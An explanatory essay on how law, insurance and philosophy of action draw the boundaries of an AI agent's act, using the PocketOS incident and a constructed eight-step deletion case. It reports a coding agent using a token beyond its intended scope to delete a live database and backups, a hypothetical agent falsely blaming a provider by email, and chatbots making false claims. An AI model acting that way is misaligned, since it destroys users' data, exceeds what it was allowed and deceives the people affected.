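# Where an AI system's action begins and ends in law, insurance and safety engineering

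## Which parts of an AI system's operation could count as its action?

In law, insurance and safety engineering, an AI system's action is whatever part of its operation a rule treats as something the system did. Legislatures, courts, insurers and engineers must all decide where that part begins and ends, because duties, payments and test results depend on it, and they decide differently. A chatbot that only answers questions leaves few places to draw these boundaries, because it just produces text, which a person reads and may act on. Many systems now also search files, run programs, send messages and make payments, and one task can pass through several companies' computers before anybody notices a result.

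### How an agent works

The core of such a system is a model, a trained network that turns an input into text or other data. The model's output is whatever it produces, before anyone does anything with it. A harness is ordinary software that feeds the model its input and carries out its commands. An agent is a model and a harness that together pursue a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web search or a file editor. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing Agent Harness* distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts, and from the platform, the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent. The developer makes the system, the deployer puts it to work, and the user gives it a task. These roles may belong to three companies or to one person.

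A run starts with the user's instruction, which the harness sends to the model with a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is an output that the harness treats as a command. A tool call names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as which file to open, in a fixed format. The harness reads the call, performs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning.

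Sensing, which means taking in files, web pages, screenshots or camera images, mostly happens through the same loop. An agent sees a file's contents because the model requested the file in an earlier tool call. Reading therefore consists of two events, the model's request and the return of the text, and a rule may count only one of them as an action.

A tool call is only text until the harness runs it. *How tool use works*, an Anthropic guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." If a model with no harness writes a valid delete command, nothing is deleted. A harness can run the command, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves. A tool call is executed when the harness or another computer carries it out.

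Who owns the computer that runs the tool also varies. In most cases, according to Anthropic, the customer's own application runs it. Anthropic's servers run web search and some code execution, usually before the customer's application receives anything. A developer can therefore both supply the model and execute the model's tool calls.

It is debatable how much the gap between a model writing a command and software running it matters in deciding what counts as the system's action. A check can be placed there, but when a harness runs every call automatically, nobody reviews the call first. Developers also train models expecting their calls to be run. Anthropic, for example, optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, including one that runs commands on a computer. Such calls are hard to compare with a paragraph that happens to mention deletion.

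### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Crane, published an account the next day. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes an agent that combined Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes away from live data, when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. It looked for an access token, which works much like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, accepted it for every kind of operation.

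The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

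*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, says Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Railway's own post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms the main events. It says the request carried valid authentication, and Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send it commands, carried it out as it would have carried out a request from a routine script. The API deleted the data immediately, whereas the same deletion on Railway's dashboard would have been delayed for 48 hours, with a chance to undo it. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

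The two companies agree on nearly the whole sequence of events but disagree about whose failure it was. Crane blames Cursor for safeguards that failed, and Railway for issuing tokens with unlimited powers and allowing deletions without confirmation. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper referred to a "rogue customer AI", which attributes the agent to the customer. Abdelwahab adds that tokens with narrower powers were available, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make that choice obvious.

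Crane also asked the agent why it had done it, and it replied with a list of the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The list is another output, written after the event in reply to a pointed question, so it is weak evidence of what happened in the model when it wrote the delete command.

In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a later case like PocketOS, in which an agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

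### The deletion case

Real incidents come with disputed details, so a constructed example, the deletion case, is more convenient for comparing rules. It has eight steps:

1. A person sets a task.
2. The agent reads files and finds an access token.
3. It reasons about what to do.
4. It writes a delete command.
5. The harness sends the command.
6. A cloud provider erases data and backups.
7. Customers lose bookings.
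8. The agent emails customers, falsely blaming the provider.

The first seven steps simplify what happened at PocketOS. The eighth is invented, and Crane reports nothing like it. It was added so that the example includes a false statement as well as destroyed data, because many rules treat words and deeds differently. Erasing the data is also a side effect, meaning a change in the world that the task did not require.

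Any rule about what an AI system did draws a boundary somewhere along this chain. The act could start with the instruction, when the system reads the file with the token, or only when the delete command appears. It could end when the command is written, when it is sent, when the data is erased, or when the bookings are lost. The act could be attributed to the user, the deployer, the developer, or the cloud provider whose machines did the erasing. Rules can also differ in the causal link to the harm they require. One may require that the system caused the loss, another only that the loss arose out of its use.

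Whether a rule extends to the lost bookings depends on where it ends the act and how close a causal link it requires. A rule that ends the act at step 4 may still extend to them if a loose link is enough, while a rule that counts the erasure as part of the act may not if the link must be close.

### Two official definitions

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to AI systems and general-purpose models, and defines both. The European Commission's *Article 3* describes an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some level of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs. Its examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, all of which "can influence physical or virtual environments".

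The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the four kinds of output named in the EU's AI Act. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but they are the fullest official reading. A prediction is an estimate of an unknown value. Content is new material such as text or images. A recommendation is a suggestion for a person to weigh, such as a candidate to hire, and it becomes a decision if a system applies it automatically. A decision involves more than the choice itself, because it implies a fully automated process in which "a certain outcome is produced in the environment surrounding the system".

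In the deletion case, this means that whether the delete command counts as a decision or a recommendation depends on the harness. The system has made a decision if the harness sends the command without asking anyone, but the same text looks more like a recommendation if the harness first shows it to a person who can reject it. The guidelines also include the outcome in the environment in their description of a decision, which ties the erasure at step 6 closely to the output.

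Whether step 5 counts as the AI system's action depends on how broadly "system" is defined. The European Commission's guidelines count software components and input and output interfaces as part of the machine, which favours including the harness even though it follows fixed rules. But the guidelines exclude programs that merely execute predefined instructions, and give database management systems as an example. The cloud provider's software, which deletes whatever an authenticated request specifies, would therefore not be an AI system in its own right. It is part of the virtual environment that the agent's output influences.

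At the start of the chain, Article 3 defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" the system. The user provides the instruction and the system directly acquires the file with the token, so both are input data. The system's request to open the file, however, is an output.

The EU's AI Act does not define agents separately. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the existing definitions suffice, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. It describes agents as able to "execute actions" and gives issuing function calls, also known as tool calls, as its example. An engineer would object that issuing a call and executing it are separate events, but the difference may hardly matter to a regulator looking at the whole system.

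English law has no comparable statute. The nearest thing to an official starting point is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, prepared by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. A senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the Taskforce, which LawTech UK runs with the Ministry of Justice's support (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement covers harm that nobody intended to cause. It is not binding, but Mishcon de Reya expects courts to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026).

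The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous". HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that the draft used "autonomous" to mean able to generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. It describes three features of this autonomy, which are an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and the user's limited ability to control the output. The final version keeps the definition. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who was a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, lists the same three features.

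All three features describe how a system gets from input to output, not what the output then does to the world. In the deletion case, the definition therefore best fits steps 3 and 4 and the composing of the email at step 8. Given the command and a valid token, the harness at step 5 and the cloud provider at step 6 predictably do what their programmers specified. One could still call the whole agent, including the harness, an autonomous technology, in which case the definition would also cover step 5 as the operation of one of its parts. On either reading, the definition excludes the erasure and the lost bookings. Contract and negligence law determine whether anyone must pay for them.

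| Step | AI Act, Article 3 | Taskforce definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Person sets task | Input | Input |
| 2. Agent reads files, finds token | Input "directly acquired"; the request to read is an output | File contents are input; the request to read is an undetermined output |
| 3. Agent reasons | Inference, the process that leads to outputs | The opaque stretch between input and output |
| 4. Agent writes delete command | Output: content, and a decision if no person reviews it | Undetermined output |
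| 5. Harness sends command | Within the system, if the harness is a component | Only if "technology" means the whole agent |
| 6. Provider erases data | Influence on a virtual environment | Outside |
| 7. Customers lose bookings | At most a further influence; the wording sets no limit | Outside |
| 8. Agent emails customers | Content, and a decision to send it | Undetermined output; the sending as at step 5 |

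The AI Act's definition is applied before any harm has happened, to determine which products the Act may regulate, so it is enough that outputs "can" influence an environment. The Taskforce wanted to identify what makes AI difficult for liability law, and concluded that it was unpredictability. The two approaches treat an approval prompt between steps 4 and 5 differently. Under the Commission's reading, the prompt can turn a decision into a recommendation. Under the Taskforce's wording, it changes little, because the model's text is as hard to foresee as before, and the user can now veto its execution but has no more control over what the model writes.

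Neither definition settles whose act the deletion is. Article 3 separately defines a provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, who uses it under its own authority. Other parts of the Act give each of them duties. The Taskforce assumes that AI is not a legal person, so responsibility must fall on someone in the supply chain. Whittaker lists the candidates the Taskforce considers: data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers and users. At PocketOS, Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and Crane's own company would fill at least four of those roles.

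## Do theories of action say where an action ends?

The EU's AI Act and the UK Taskforce place the boundary of an AI system's output at different steps of the deletion case. Philosophers have argued over a similar question about people since the 1950s. One hand movement can have a long series of effects, and it is hard to say how many things the person did or when they finished. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is, face the related problem of where an agent ends and its environment begins.

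### One act under many descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man moving his arm up and down to work a pump that supplies a house with poisoned water. He is therefore also poisoning the people who live there. He is casting a shadow on a rockery and making the pump click too. All of these are true descriptions of what he is doing. Anscombe considers whether he is performing as many actions as there are descriptions, and concludes that he is performing only one.

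The man means to pump, but he may never have noticed the clicking, so his action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains how asking "Why?" puts the descriptions in order. He is moving his arm because he is pumping, and he is pumping because he is replenishing the water supply. Eventually the answers no longer describe what he is doing now, only what he intends for the future.

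Donald Davidson took the same view in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A man flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one act with four descriptions. The man did not alert the prowler intentionally, but alerting the prowler was the same act as flipping the switch, which he did intend. Davidson therefore holds that a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under at least one description. Spilling coffee is a person's action if they empty the cup on purpose, even if they think it holds tea, but not if somebody else jogs their arm.

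In a later essay, "Agency", Davidson argued that all these descriptions describe a bodily movement, setting aside mental acts such as deciding. He wrote, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." He later added a note that this sentence misleads out of context. People do sink ships and build dams, but he claimed that doing so is the same event as moving their bodies in circumstances where the movement has those results.

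Davidson considers a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, and argues that the killing took no longer than the movement of her hand. In moving her hand, the queen did something that caused the king's death. Doing something that causes a death is causing a death, and causing a death is killing. Davidson denies that the killing is a further act caused by the movement, because the queen would then have caused herself to kill the king, yet once she has moved her hand there is nothing left for her to do. He also denies that the killing is a longer event made up of the movement and the death, because he takes the death to be part of how the act is described and not part of the act itself.

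The main objection to Davidson's view is that, if the queen pours the poison on Monday and the king dies on Friday, the view seems to imply that she killed him four days before he died. Anscombe had raised the same difficulty about when the man at the pump poisons the household. A defender can reply that Monday's act can be described as a killing only from Friday. Historians likewise date a prime minister's birth to a day when the baby held no office. Davidson published one answer to the objection in 1969 and replaced it with another in 1985.

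### The accordion effect

Joel Feinberg noticed that people easily stretch the description of an action to include its consequences, and called this the accordion effect. In the passage that Davidson discusses, Jones turns a key, opens a door, startles Smith and kills Smith, all with one set of bodily movements. A speaker can limit the description to the turn of the key or, as Feinberg put it, "puff out an action to include an effect". Feinberg also held that opening a door requires an earlier act, such as moving a hand, as its means. On this view, an act may last until the door opens or until Smith dies, depending on how much the speaker includes.

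Davidson objected that an act which includes Smith's death lasts longer than the turn of a key, so the two cannot be the same act. Feinberg therefore could not hold both that there was one act and that it grew. Davidson proposed that the act does not grow, but its descriptions can include more of its consequences. As Davidson conceded, Feinberg can accept this without giving up much, because Feinberg's main concern was responsibility, and people still hold Jones responsible for what turning the key led to.

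Davidson thought the accordion effect applied only to agents. If Jones swings a bat, which hits a ball, which breaks a window, Jones broke the window, but we wouldn't say the bat did. The agent must also have done something intentionally. If a naval officer presses a button meaning to order tea, and instead fires a torpedo that sinks a ship, he has sunk the ship. If a wave had thrown him against the button, he would not have sunk it.

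A second agent makes it even harder to say where an action ends. If Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford intentionally, Jones did not shoot Clifford, and Davidson leaves open whether Jones killed him. Courts have their own tests of causation for such cases.

### A separate act for each property

Alvin Goldman counts many more acts, because he defines an act as a person's exemplifying a property at a time. Flipping a switch, turning on a light and alerting a prowler are different properties, so a man who does all three performs three acts. Goldman's *Action and Crime* defends this view against the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who holds that every complex act is identical to a bodily movement.

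*Act individuation and basic acts*, a set of course notes, explains Leibniz's law, on which Goldman's side relies. If x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. Flipping the switch caused the light to come on, but it sounds wrong to say that turning on the light caused the light to come on. If it is wrong, something is true of the flipping that is not true of the turning on, so they are two acts. The timing puzzle also becomes easier, because the queen's killing of the king can have a different date from the movement of her hand.

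Davidson's defenders can answer that the second sentence sounds wrong only because "turning on the light" already mentions the effect. *By*, a paper on the grammar of sentences such as "she killed him by poisoning him", supports them. It treats such a sentence as describing one event in two ways, with one of the descriptions coming from both verbs together. The paper claims that the main arguments against Anscombe's view fail because they don't account for this.

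Critics usually complain that Goldman's theory has too many acts and no obvious way to connect them. Flipping the switch caused the light to come on, but it did not cause the man's act of turning on the light, so ordinary causation cannot connect the two acts. Goldman replied that they are connected by a relation he called level-generation. In suitable circumstances, a basic act generates others, either by having an effect or because a convention applies, as when a driver signals by putting out an arm. The acts then form a connected structure that can be counted as a unit. *Ways and Means* finds level-generation useful but rejects Goldman's account of basic acts, which he defined as those a person can perform without knowing how one act generates another.

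Both sides agree that the queen moved her hand, that the king died as a result and that she killed him. They disagree about whether "the killing" and "the movement" refer to the same action.

### Agents without a skin

Davidson could treat bodily movements as basic because a person has a body, and he wrote of what an agent does "in the world beyond his skin". Software has no skin, and researchers in agent foundations cannot assume that an agent has one, because they want a theory that covers any agent.

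*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so his inputs and outputs are obvious. Most formal models describe agents like Alexei. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, the agent sends out an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material, so she has no well-defined inputs and outputs. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, one of them may see its decision as controlling both robots or only itself, depending on where it draws the boundary around "yourself".

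Even the effects of an action become hard to define. To evaluate an action *A*, an agent might work out the probability of some result *B* if it does *A*:

P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A*)

An agent that is part of the world it reasons about may be able to predict its own behaviour. If it is certain that it will not do *A*, then P(*A*) is zero and the formula gives 0/0, so the agent cannot use it to calculate what *A* would have led to. This matters because people usually work out what an action changed by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened, and formal measures of side effects rely on such comparisons too.

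*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines versions of AIXI that try to explain their actions with the same rules they use for their observations. It finds few useful guarantees about the agent's sequence of actions, so it analyses the worst case, as if an adversary had chosen the sequence.

Software agents are more like Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in, than Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it. An agent that can run commands on the computer that runs its harness may be able to edit the harness's settings, or leave a file that the agent will read later. This makes it harder to separate what the system takes in from what it does than the loop of tool calls suggests.

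### Cartesian frames

One response is to study how different boundaries relate to one another instead of looking for the true one. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds *W* as a triple (*A*, *E*, ·). *A* is the set of options open to the agent, and *E* is the set of possible states of the environment. The dot is a function that takes one member of each set and returns the resulting world.

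In Garrabrant's earlier *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent can ensure a fact if at least one of its options makes the fact true whatever the environment does. It can prevent a fact if at least one option makes the fact false whatever the environment does, and it controls a fact if it can do both. In the paper's example, the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella, but not whether it rains.

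Sending the delete command gives another two-by-two frame, in which the model is the agent and the harness is its environment. For simplicity, this frame assumes that the cloud provider erases the data whenever it receives the command.

| | Harness runs the command | Harness blocks the command |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the delete command | Data erased | Data kept |
| Model does not write it | Data kept | Data kept |

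The model can prevent the erasure by not writing the command, but it cannot ensure the erasure, because the harness may block the command. It therefore does not control whether the data survives. If the harness runs every command automatically, the right-hand column disappears, and the model does control whether the data survives. If the harness is instead counted as part of the agent, the combined agent chooses both the row and the column, and again controls the erasure. Garrabrant and colleagues call this move internalising, and call the reverse, moving one of the agent's choices into the environment, externalising.

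The number of available acts depends explicitly on how much detail *W* contains. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two options as the same act if they lead to the same world in every environment. Suppose *W* records only whether the data eventually disappears. In April 2026, deleting it through Railway's API would then have been the same act as deleting it through the dashboard and letting the 48-hour delay run out. If *W* also records the delay, they would have been two acts. Davidson and Goldman disagreed about a slightly different question, since a frame lists what an agent could do rather than what it did.

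Garrabrant hoped the theory would depend less on whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. An agent can control facts a long way downstream, so there is no need to pick a single point as the output. But the framework assumes that the agent can choose freely among its options. The definition needs only two sets and a function, so someone could write a frame in which a rock is the agent.

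### A test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. This excludes a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit meets the definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

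Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. Going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting the cheese and going left gives it 30%, so it should go right. If somebody changes this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should start going left.

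Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They list the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. They pair each variable with another that represents the rule governing it, such as how slippery the ice is. An experimenter changes one rule at a time, in a way the mouse can learn about, and checks whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes. The experimenter then stops the choice from having its usual effects. If the mouse stops adapting, it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about, and the procedure classes the choice as a decision.

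A similar cut separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop taking the ice into account, so its position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies the agents, decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best choice available.

When applied to consequences, the test helps separate effects that a system is steering towards from effects that merely happen. In the deletion case, one could ask whether the agent would still have written the command if it had known that deleting the volume would not fix its login credentials problem, and whether it would have written it if no bookings had depended on the data. If the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes, the agent was steering towards a fix, and the lost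 bookings were incidental. Both the fix and the losses may still matter to a court or an insurer.

It is less clear whether a trained model counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would keep operating a heater in the same way even if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour, because the training process adapts but the finished system generally does not. A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but if it is told in its instructions that the delete tool now only archives files, it may well use the tool differently. Whether the model counts as an agent could therefore depend on whether the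 experimenter treats the changed instruction as new information for the same system or as a change to the system itself.

The results also depend on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues call decisions "frame-dependent". If the analyst leaves out a real decision but includes a variable it directly affects, the procedure labels that variable as the decision. An investigator with only the cloud provider's records might therefore place the decision at the request the provider received, while one with the model's transcript would place it at the point where the model wrote the command.

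The number of agents can change in the same way. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which one component, the actor, chooses actions on the advice of another, the critic. A detailed diagram shows two agents and a coarser one shows a single agent, and both are accurate. However, when a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent. That would be a serious fault in a dispute over whether an act was the user's or the deployer's.

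*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure finds an agent in a model that includes the variables for rules, but none in essentially the same model without them. It also criticises the yes-or-no verdict and offers a graded measure instead, based on how accurately one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal. Kenton and colleagues had accepted that the choice of variables matters, and advised analysts to include only things they know how to measure and change. This advice narrows the choice, but several sets of variables can still satisfy it.

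### Systems whose intentions are disputed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard conception of action, due to Anscombe and Davidson, in which intentional action is more basic than action. It is disputed whether an AI model intends anything. If it does not, on Davidson's account none of the steps in the deletion case is the model's action, and the model is like the bat. The user intentionally set the task, and that act led to the deletion. By the accordion effect, the user deleted the data, though not on purpose.

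If the model has intentions, it is in the position of Smith, who fired the gun, and the user is in the position of Jones. It is then debatable whether the user deleted anything. So in Davidson's theory, whose act the deletion was can depend on whether the model has intentions, even if everyone agrees about what happened on the computers.

Kenton and colleagues' test avoids this problem because an experimenter can check whether a system adapts without deciding whether it has a mind. Davidson's distinction between an event and its descriptions doesn't require machines to have intentions either. A single event can break both a rule against sending a certain command and a rule against destroying records. Davidson says that when we hold someone liable for the results of an act, we are pointing out that the act had those results, not attributing a second act to them. He leaves it to others to decide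 which results should count.

Davidson comes closest to fixing where an act ends, since for him it is over when the body stops moving. To apply this to an AI system, somebody must first decide what corresponds to the body. If it is the model alone, the act ends when the model has written the command. If it includes the harness, the act ends when the harness has sent the command. Davidson's argument about the queen favours neither choice. But this dependence on a choice does not make every answer arbitrary, because two people who agree on the options, the environment and the possible worlds can read off from the frame whether the model controlled the erasure.

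Ulatowski tested the theories of Davidson and Goldman on members of the public and found that people separated actions differently depending on whether the outcome was morally good or bad. Ordinary judgement is therefore not a neutral way to settle the matter, and Ulatowski concluded that it seems mistaken to expect one account to apply in every case.

In *Action Individuation*, Maher (2011) goes further and argues that actions differ by their place in a system of norms, meaning what licenses them and what they license. The PocketOS token, for example, permitted far more in Railway's software than Crane had intended. On Maher's account, Crane and Railway could agree about every event in those nine seconds and still disagree about which act took place.

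## Is generated text a company's statement, a product or mere information?

The deletion case ends with the agent falsely telling customers by email that the cloud provider lost their bookings. The provider may want to sue, and a court would first have to decide how to classify the email. If it is a statement by the company that deployed the agent, defamation law applies to the company much as it would if an employee had written it. If it is mere information, product liability law usually doesn't cover it, and anyone it harms normally has to prove carelessness. If it is part of a product, the manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. The same email may count as a statement under one law and as information under another.

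### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are model-written summaries that Google displays above the ordinary search results. In January 2026 somebody searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests for that name. The overview began with "Yes". It described the shop as known for dubious practices, listed features of the alleged scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers on what to do. One of the sources it cited, a law firm's warning about other businesses, did not mention the publisher.

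The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used and pointed them to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court issued an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026).

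German law distinguishes a direct interferer, whose own conduct causes an infringement, from an indirect one, who contributes to someone else's infringement. Ordinary search engines are indirect interferers. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that they need to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation, because they cannot vet every page they find and the internet would be unusable without search engines. LG München I, however, held that Google was a direct interferer because the overview answered the question in its own words and headings and, above all, connected the publisher to businesses although none of the linked pages did. The court attributed the overview to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

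Because the claim appeared on none of the linked pages, it was not a third party's statement. That alone does not make it Google's, since a garbled text might be nobody's statement. The argument about control gives a reason to attribute it to Google, and the court added a practical argument. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because they had never made the claim. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false claim that took some checking to disprove.

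Google argued that users can see the links, understand that the summary rests on other people's pages and know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. German courts hold publishers responsible for a headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview was complete on its own, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The court observed that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to check every link.

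The other defences also failed. The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that merely host other people's content, and the court held that Google had done more than that. The court also declined to apply the 2018 reasoning, because links alone already make the internet usable. Google had stopped showing the disputed texts, but that was not enough, because its algorithms might produce them again and it had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. The court left open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when somebody complains, which made no difference here because the publisher had complained.

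Google could invoke freedom of expression, but the court gave that freedom little weight because an algorithm produced the text and it did not express anyone's conviction. An overview can therefore be Google's own statement for liability purposes and still receive less protection than a person's opinion.

The court also considered where a statement ends. The publisher asked it to ban the claim that the publisher sold subscriptions by dubious means and ran debt collection. The court refused because it found this claim in neither overview and thought readers could at most infer it. A speaker is responsible for an unstated claim only if the claim is factual and readers cannot avoid inferring it. The principle is clear, but its application here is puzzling, because the first overview, as LG München I reproduces it, closes by warning of a known scheme that does both.

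Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal and said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the ruling was not yet final. Under German procedure, an appeal against an interim injunction can go no further than the higher regional court, so this case cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice unless one side starts full proceedings.

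### Other German courts

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court reached the opposite result about the same feature. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor objected that Google's AI named its brands alongside cheap imitations and linked to the imitators' shops. EU trade mark law required the distributor to show that Google controlled the use of the brand names and used them in its own commercial communication. The court found neither, holding that an attentive user recognises the overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. It also held that Google does not control the overview's content, because that depends on what third parties have published and on the patterns the AI finds in it.

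SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the two rulings need not conflict. The Berlin texts largely kept to their sources, whereas the Munich text added accusations and advice. The more an answer evaluates and departs from its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the provider's own. This distinction explains the results better than it explains the courts' reasoning. The Munich court relied on Google's control over its algorithms, while the Berlin court denied that Google had a determining influence over their output. In both cases, Google built and tuned the system but did not choose its individual sentences.

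A third court has since sided with Munich. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an order of 24 September from the regional court in Aachen. Google's conversational AI Mode had attributed another professor's suspension and criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor told Google on the day he found out, and Google declined to act. The court held that Google could easily have learned that the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. But the court also relied on Google's knowledge of the error, so the order does not establish liability for a mistake that nobody has reported.

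Google both develops and deploys its overviews, so these cases do not show which role matters. On 12 May, the higher regional court in Hamm ruled on a chatbot that a medical practice had deployed but a contractor had built. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court held the practice liable for what the chatbot on its website told consumers. The chatbot had falsely described the practice's two doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and had given them two specialist titles that do not exist. The practice argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human had decided on its answers and that its training material was accurate.

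The Hamm court answered that the practice had decided to use the chatbot, and that nobody needed to decide on each reply. It found that the practice had proved its control over the chatbot after the complaint, when it added an instruction about such questions and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. On this reasoning, almost any chatbot that a deployer can reconfigure is under the deployer's control.

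In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno adds rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg and sees German courts converging on liability. The Berlin judgment is an exception, though the court applied a narrower test from trade mark law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the matter at least for unfair competition law.

### Air Canada's chatbot and English defamation law

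DLA Piper finds the Hamm ruling consistent with a 2024 Canadian decision about a company's chatbot. The best-known such decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. Its answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it did not grant the reduction after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

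Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which required it, unlike the Munich court, to find that the company had failed to take reasonable care.

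The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce changed its account of who publishes AI-generated text under English defamation law between the draft and final versions of its legal statement. According to Mishcon de Reya, the draft distinguished primary publishers, who create defamatory material, from secondary publishers, who only spread it and have statutory protection. The taskforce then considered whether the creator of an autonomous system was a primary publisher of its output. The final version drops this distinction and counts people as publishers if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A company is more likely to count as a publisher if it reviews the output by hand before publication or deliberately deploys the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business.

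A company might conclude that it is safer not to read what its system writes. The factor about deliberate deployment reduces this incentive, because a newspaper that publishes AI articles unread would still have authorised them. The agent in the deletion case is harder to classify. Its deployer wanted it to fix software and nobody reviewed the email, but somebody had given it the means to write to customers. The Taskforce considers such questions highly dependent on the facts.

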